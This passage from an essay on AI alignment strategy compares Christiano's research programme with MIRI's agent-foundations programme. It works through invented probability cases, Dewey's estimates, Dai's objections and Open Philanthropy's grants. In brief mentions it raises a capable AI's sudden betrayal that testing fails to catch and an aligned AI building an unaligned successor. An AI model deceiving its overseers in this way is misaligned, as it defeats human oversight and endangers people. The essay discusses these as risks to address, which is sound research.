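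Let V(C) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if people pursue only Christiano's programme, V(M) the chance if they pursue only MIRI's, V(CM) the chance if they pursue both, and V(0) the chance if they pursue neither. MIRI's programme then adds V(M) − V(0) on its own and V(CM) − V(C) alongside Christiano's. If it adds less alongside Christiano's than on its own, the two are substitutes, and if it adds more, they are complements. The difference between the two gains is

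V(CM) − V(C) − V(M) + V(0)

This difference is the same if C and M are swapped, so if Christiano's programme reduces the value of MIRI's by eight percentage points, MIRI's reduces the value of his by the same amount. Either programme would be unnecessary only if the gain from adding it to the other were close to zero, which a negative difference alone does not establish.

### Three invented cases

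All the percentages in these cases are invented, and V(0) is zero throughout.

Suppose that success in either programme is enough to avoid catastrophe, and that Christiano's has a 40% chance of succeeding and MIRI's an independent 20% chance. If both are pursued, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 52%. MIRI's programme therefore adds 12 points to Christiano's 40, compared with 20 on its own. Christiano's adds 32 points to MIRI's 20, compared with 40 on its own, so it also loses 8 points, but that is a smaller share of its value.

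Now suppose a safe AI needs both. The chance of getting both is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. MIRI's programme adds nothing on its own but 8 percentage points alongside Christiano's. A donor who believed this would have no reason to fund one unless someone was funding the other.

The remaining case again assumes that either programme is enough, but that both depend on solving a shared problem, such as making induction reliable. There is a 50% chance that anyone solves it. If someone does, Christiano's programme succeeds 80% of the time and MIRI's 40%. Their overall chances are still 40% and 20%, but pursuing both now gives only 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.6), or 44%, so MIRI's programme adds just 4 points. It is a poor fallback because five times in six, when Christiano's programme fails, nobody has solved the shared problem, so MIRI's fails too.

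Work on the shared problem is worth much more than work specific to either programme. If people are pursuing both programmes, raising the chance of solving the shared problem from 50% to 60% adds almost 9 points to the overall chance of success. Raising MIRI's own odds from 40% to 50% adds 1 point, and raising Christiano's from 80% to 90% adds 3. If MIRI's researchers improved the odds on the shared problem by ten points, their programme would add almost 13 points to Christiano's instead of 4, and most of that gain would come from their results on the shared problem rather than from having a fallback.

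In 2017, Christiano said that the two programmes shared their difficulties with induction and deliberation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he extended the point to other kinds of AI, saying that each algorithm has its own alignment problem but many subproblems recur. He expected that aligning expert systems, which reason from rules that people write down, would involve much of the same reasoning as aligning learners. He also doubted that a working method would look anything like his pseudocode for amplification. If he is right, much of his programme's value may lie in the subproblems it solves along the way.

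### What Dewey's percentages measure

Dewey's 2017 assessment of HRAD comes close to applying this test, because he estimated HRAD's usefulness both without other alignment research and with it.

He first estimated a 25% or so chance that HRAD's descriptions of reasoning would apply to early advanced AI, then lowered the figure to about 20% because few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work. The 20% was his credence that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI around the time advanced AI first became possible, if HRAD had reached a high level of maturity and people had done relatively little other alignment research. With a reasonable amount of other research, his credence fell to about 10%, which he thought was the figure that mattered for decisions.

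On these numbers, other research halves the value of HRAD. The two are substitutes, but HRAD is far from unnecessary.

Dewey's two percentages both assume that HRAD matures, so neither is the chance that MIRI succeeds. If HRAD had a 30% chance of maturing in time, it would significantly help in 6% of cases without other research and in 3% with it. HRAD could also help significantly without preventing a catastrophe. The ratio between the two percentages is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

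Dewey also wrote "75%?" next to the heading of his discussion of other research. This was his credence in the heading's claim that other research, especially "learning to reason from humans", looked more promising than HRAD. He could have held that credence while expecting neither approach to succeed, so it was not the chance that learning from humans would work. If it had been, and success had made HRAD unnecessary, the 20% should have fallen to about 5%, assuming the two were independent.

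Dewey used "learning to reason from humans" to mean training an AI to reason in steps that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. He relied heavily on Christiano's writing but was describing a broader group of methods. He argued that such an AI could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed, and that it could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting. It would not have to copy human judgement perfectly. Dewey quoted Christiano's remark that an AI with even the vaguest understanding of people would know that they would not approve of being killed. Yudkowsky's objection about the Chinese Room applies here too.

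One of Dewey's reasons for not being more confident was that some parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty or a universal prior that isn't malign, might be needed to make learned systems reliable. A safe AI would then need both programmes. He thought this was unlikely, but it was the main way he could see HRAD becoming a prerequisite for learning from humans. His 10% therefore includes some futures in which HRAD is indispensable, as well as those in which it is a fallback.

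He also expected some warning if developers lacked a basic understanding they needed. Earlier, weaker systems would probably fail in ways that revealed the gap, and researchers could then go back to the theory. He made an exception for failures that appear only when an AI is very capable, such as a sudden betrayal. Testing is also worst at finding these failures, so the warning might not come where people need it most.

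### Objections to the assessment

Dai responded to this assessment by complaining that few people had publicly criticised Christiano's approach. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. He suspected that several people had each thought of a different objection to Christiano's approach and decided that it wasn't so bad, without knowing how many other objections there were.

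Dewey partly agreed. But he thought the gap was much smaller in the basic reasons for finding each approach promising, and he had found Christiano's reasons easier to understand. Dai answered that they might be easier because so few people had challenged them. For example, if an overseer disapproves of a powerful but dangerous technique, the AI has to keep up with rivals that use it without using it itself. Once a critic points this out, defenders have to explain how the AI could do that, and their case becomes harder to follow. Dai thought MIRI had been through many more conversations of this kind. He also noticed that Christiano had added notes to one of his own 2016 posts saying it was not at all clear that robust learning was possible.

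The lack of scrutiny makes any estimate of the chances of Christiano's approach less certain, though it does not show that the approach was worse than it looked. MIRI's value as a fallback depends on that estimate. In an earlier discussion, Christiano had put the chance that his overall approach could work at "something like 50-50" and described MIRI's answer as "obviously not". If MIRI's programme has an independent 20% chance of working, it raises the chance that at least one approach works by 10 percentage points on Christiano's estimate and by nearly 20 on MIRI's.

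Christiano remained fairly hopeful. In 2019 he gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the problem on paper in advance. Two years later, in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, he gave about even odds that someone could develop an algorithm for aligning powerful learned systems that looks on paper as if it should simply work. He thought most people around him were less optimistic. He had also warned AI Impacts that his numbers were "very made up" and that he would give different ones if asked again.

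The two sides also disagreed about what to try first. Christiano thought researchers should try the easy approaches thoroughly before asking everyone to work on a very hard one. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that part of the disagreement was about which approaches were easy. A chain of AIs that each train a more intelligent one looked harder to Soares than the problems MIRI was working on.

Trying Christiano's approach first is useful even if it fails. He told AI Impacts that he would expect to learn why it had failed and which parts of the problem were hard. He also thought that a clear argument that existing methods could not work would make people more willing to hold back from building unsafe AI. Such a failure would make MIRI's programme more valuable, if enough time remained to carry it out.

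Dai also objected to Open Philanthropy's choice of advisers on its 2016 grant to MIRI. All four technical advisers, including Christiano, either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it. Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted anyone similarly likely to be critical about its grant to OpenAI, where two of the four advisers worked. A commenter critical of deep learning thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea, but agreed that the public explanation of it did not reflect well on the funder. He could not think of anyone outside MIRI who knew MIRI's work better than Christiano. Dai named eight researchers from MIRI's online forum whom the funder could have asked.

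Dewey had already considered whether AI researchers might be undervaluing HRAD for social reasons. He thought this had happened to MIRI's work on decision theory, which few professional philosophers advocated, although the few he knew who had studied it closely had a high opinion of it. He did not conclude the same about HRAD, partly because he knew of no similar group of AI researchers who had studied it and been impressed.

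### What the funder did

In 2016 Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from eight academics. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other research it might support, though it called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have allowed MIRI to hire four to six more researchers.

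The grant to OpenAI was much larger. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) put it at $30 million over three years.

In October 2017, a few months after Dewey's assessment, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced a three-year, $3.75 million grant, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) called this by far the largest contribution MIRI had received.

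The main reason for the change was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. The funder had not previously found such a researcher who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. This was the sort of evidence that Dewey had found missing, although it came from one reviewer rather than a group. The funder remained sceptical overall because of its advisers' views, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety.

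A research programme is more valuable as a fallback if it works differently from the others, because it is more likely to succeed where they fail. This argument is weaker if Christiano is right that his programme and MIRI's face many of the same problems, because they could then fail together even if they look very different.

Dewey had also favoured supporting some HRAD research despite his 10% estimate, because other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it and the funder's money would make more of a difference there. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size to keep gathering evidence on whether HRAD would be useful, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

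In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, writing that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. In 2020 it recommended a further $7,703,750. Together with the first grant, these total about $14.6 million in general support.

These sums are only a rough guide to what the funder thought of the two programmes. OpenAI did much more than Christiano's research, and MIRI could spend its grants as it chose, including on its search for new foundations for optimisation.

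### Whether the programmes seek the same outcome

Asking whether success in one approach would make the other unnecessary assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as success. Christiano told AI Impacts that he and MIRI would probably agree about which AIs were aligned if they could see everything the AIs did, but that they disagreed about what it would mean to win. As he understood it, MIRI thought a win should also deal with a long list of later challenges, such as the possibility that an aligned AI builds another AI that isn't aligned.

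Christiano thought the first AI should deal with some of the problems on MIRI's agenda, such as how to trust a more intelligent successor. It would be much more intelligent than today's researchers and would know more about the situation, so their work was less likely to make the difference. He wanted to leave the next generation, by which he mostly meant AIs, in about as good a position as the people who built them. If he succeeded, these problems would still need solving, but humans wouldn't have to solve them.

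Leaving the problem to the first aligned AI is reasonable if that AI is a capable researcher and has time to work on it. It is riskier if the AI is much better at designing its successor than at judging whether the successor is safe.

The programmes also differ on how capable an aligned AI has to be. Christiano considered it essential for an aligned AI to be competitive, meaning close to an unaligned one in cost and performance. He thought MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI that does one thing, partly because MIRI was more pessimistic about alignment.

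He told Filan that he is most afraid of an algorithm whose outputs are, for reasons nobody understands, especially likely to be both profitable and disastrous. Competitiveness matters to him because a company that refuses to use those outputs leaves the profits to its competitors, and the people willing to take the risk end up steering humanity.

Even a modest handicap can matter if it lasts. Suppose aligned and unaligned AIs start with equal resources, and the unaligned ones increase theirs by 25% a year. If the aligned ones manage 20%, they will have 31% of the total after 20 years. At 10%, they will have 7%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody intervenes.

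MIRI's plan, as Dai understood it, could avoid this contest. A leading project would gain a decisive advantage by building an AI that was better than its rivals at a few especially important tasks. But if a safe system takes two years longer to build than an unsafe one, a six-month lead is not enough unless someone holds the others back. Since 2024, MIRI has wanted governments to hold back other projects.

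Suppose a narrow aligned AI is enough for a good outcome in half of all possible futures, while a competitive one is enough in all of them. If Christiano's programme produced a competitive AI, MIRI's would add nothing. If MIRI's programme produced a narrow one, Christiano's would still be valuable in the other half of those futures. If it had a 40% chance of success, it would raise the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. Christiano's success would therefore make MIRI's work unnecessary more often than the reverse.

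That conclusion holds only if Christiano reaches the more demanding goal. A version of amplification that was safe but cost ten times as much as ordinary training would also need a protected lead.

### Drawing the field away from opaque designs

Christiano asked for the two approaches to be compared on a fixed goal. Either method can be somewhat slower than the best unsafe one if the goal is to help one leading project stay ahead, but both have to be fast if the goal is to match every rival.

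Dai answered that HRAD might lead mainstream researchers to prefer designs they understood, which would leave an aligned AI with fewer opaque systems to keep up with. Opaque systems are hard to compete with safely, because nobody knows how they work and copying their computations blindly would be dangerous. Anyone using Christiano's approach would always have to worry about competitors who let their AI use whatever techniques worked. On this argument, HRAD could help Christiano even if his own system used none of its results.

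Another commenter thought both approaches might conceivably move the field towards safer designs, but thought neither likely to. MIRI hoped that basic insights would make AI better in general, and Christiano hoped to make AI safe with almost no loss of performance. The commenter expected safe AI to remain much less capable than unsafe AI, and thought the only answer in that case was to be the front-runner.

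Developers mostly choose methods that perform well, so MIRI's work on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD) would make Christiano's work unnecessary only if it produced AI that performed better and was easier to understand. MIRI's own search for an alternative to gradient descent largely failed, and the most capable AI systems of 2026 are still trained neural networks. A future theory could change this, but if it made AI much more powerful, careless developers could use it too.

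### When to work on the theory

People may disagree partly because they have different uses for HRAD in mind. *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, a summary of the public debates, says it isn't clear what the disagreement is about, so it describes several possible worlds, each with its own case for the research. HRAD complements Christiano's work if it gives developers clearer concepts for predicting and fixing faults in whatever AI they build, but it is mainly a substitute if it gives them a precise theory from which to build an agent they understand.

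In his question-and-answer session in spring 2021, Christiano said that agent foundations, especially logical inductors and to a lesser extent Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, sometimes helped him think about systems that reason. They gave him examples and ways to make sense of a messy system. He thought the work had "significant value" but would much rather see researchers go "for the throat", the phrase Taylor had used to praise Christiano's agenda, and take up other questions as they arose.

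Christiano valued agent foundations somewhat less than Kosoy's learning-theoretic research, but more than an effort to work out from cause-and-effect diagrams what an AI has an incentive to influence. He didn't expect to apply the algorithms from Kosoy's research directly to alignment, and he thought the research was less useful than more direct work, though "not by a huge factor". He called all these opinions half-baked and said he did not know some of the work well.

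Later that year, he told Filan more about when he would turn to theory, using the example of bounded rationality, the study of how to reason well with limited time and computing power. He expected alignment researchers to need a better understanding of it eventually. But he wanted to keep working on a concrete alignment problem until he needed that understanding, because he would then know more precisely what he needed from a theory. Starting with the theory was "not totally crazy", he said, but it scared him because there is probably no complete theory of such things, and it is hard to do research without knowing what one is trying to find out.

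Even when he reached such a point, he would usually read existing work on the subject and go back to designing his algorithm rather than stop to develop the theory. In his experience, starting from specific problems generally worked well in computer science. He thought it might work less well in sciences where much of the work is observing nature, but admitted that he knew little of their history.

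This method works only if somebody has already done the research it draws on, so agent foundations has a role even in a programme that never sets out to study it. The method is also risky if the theory takes a long time to develop. Suppose powerful AI will arrive in 15 years, the theory takes ten years to develop, and the need for it becomes clear after eight. Researchers who wait until then will finish three years too late. Those who start now will finish in time, but much of their effort will be wasted if the theory turns out not to be needed. Christiano's preference makes most sense if the gaps are small enough to fill quickly. Soares expected them to be large, and thought developers would find them especially hard to fill late in a project.

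ARC's work on estimators is the closest thing to a test of Christiano's method. Logical induction was a useful comparison for him and his colleagues, but they themselves still had to look for the theory they needed.
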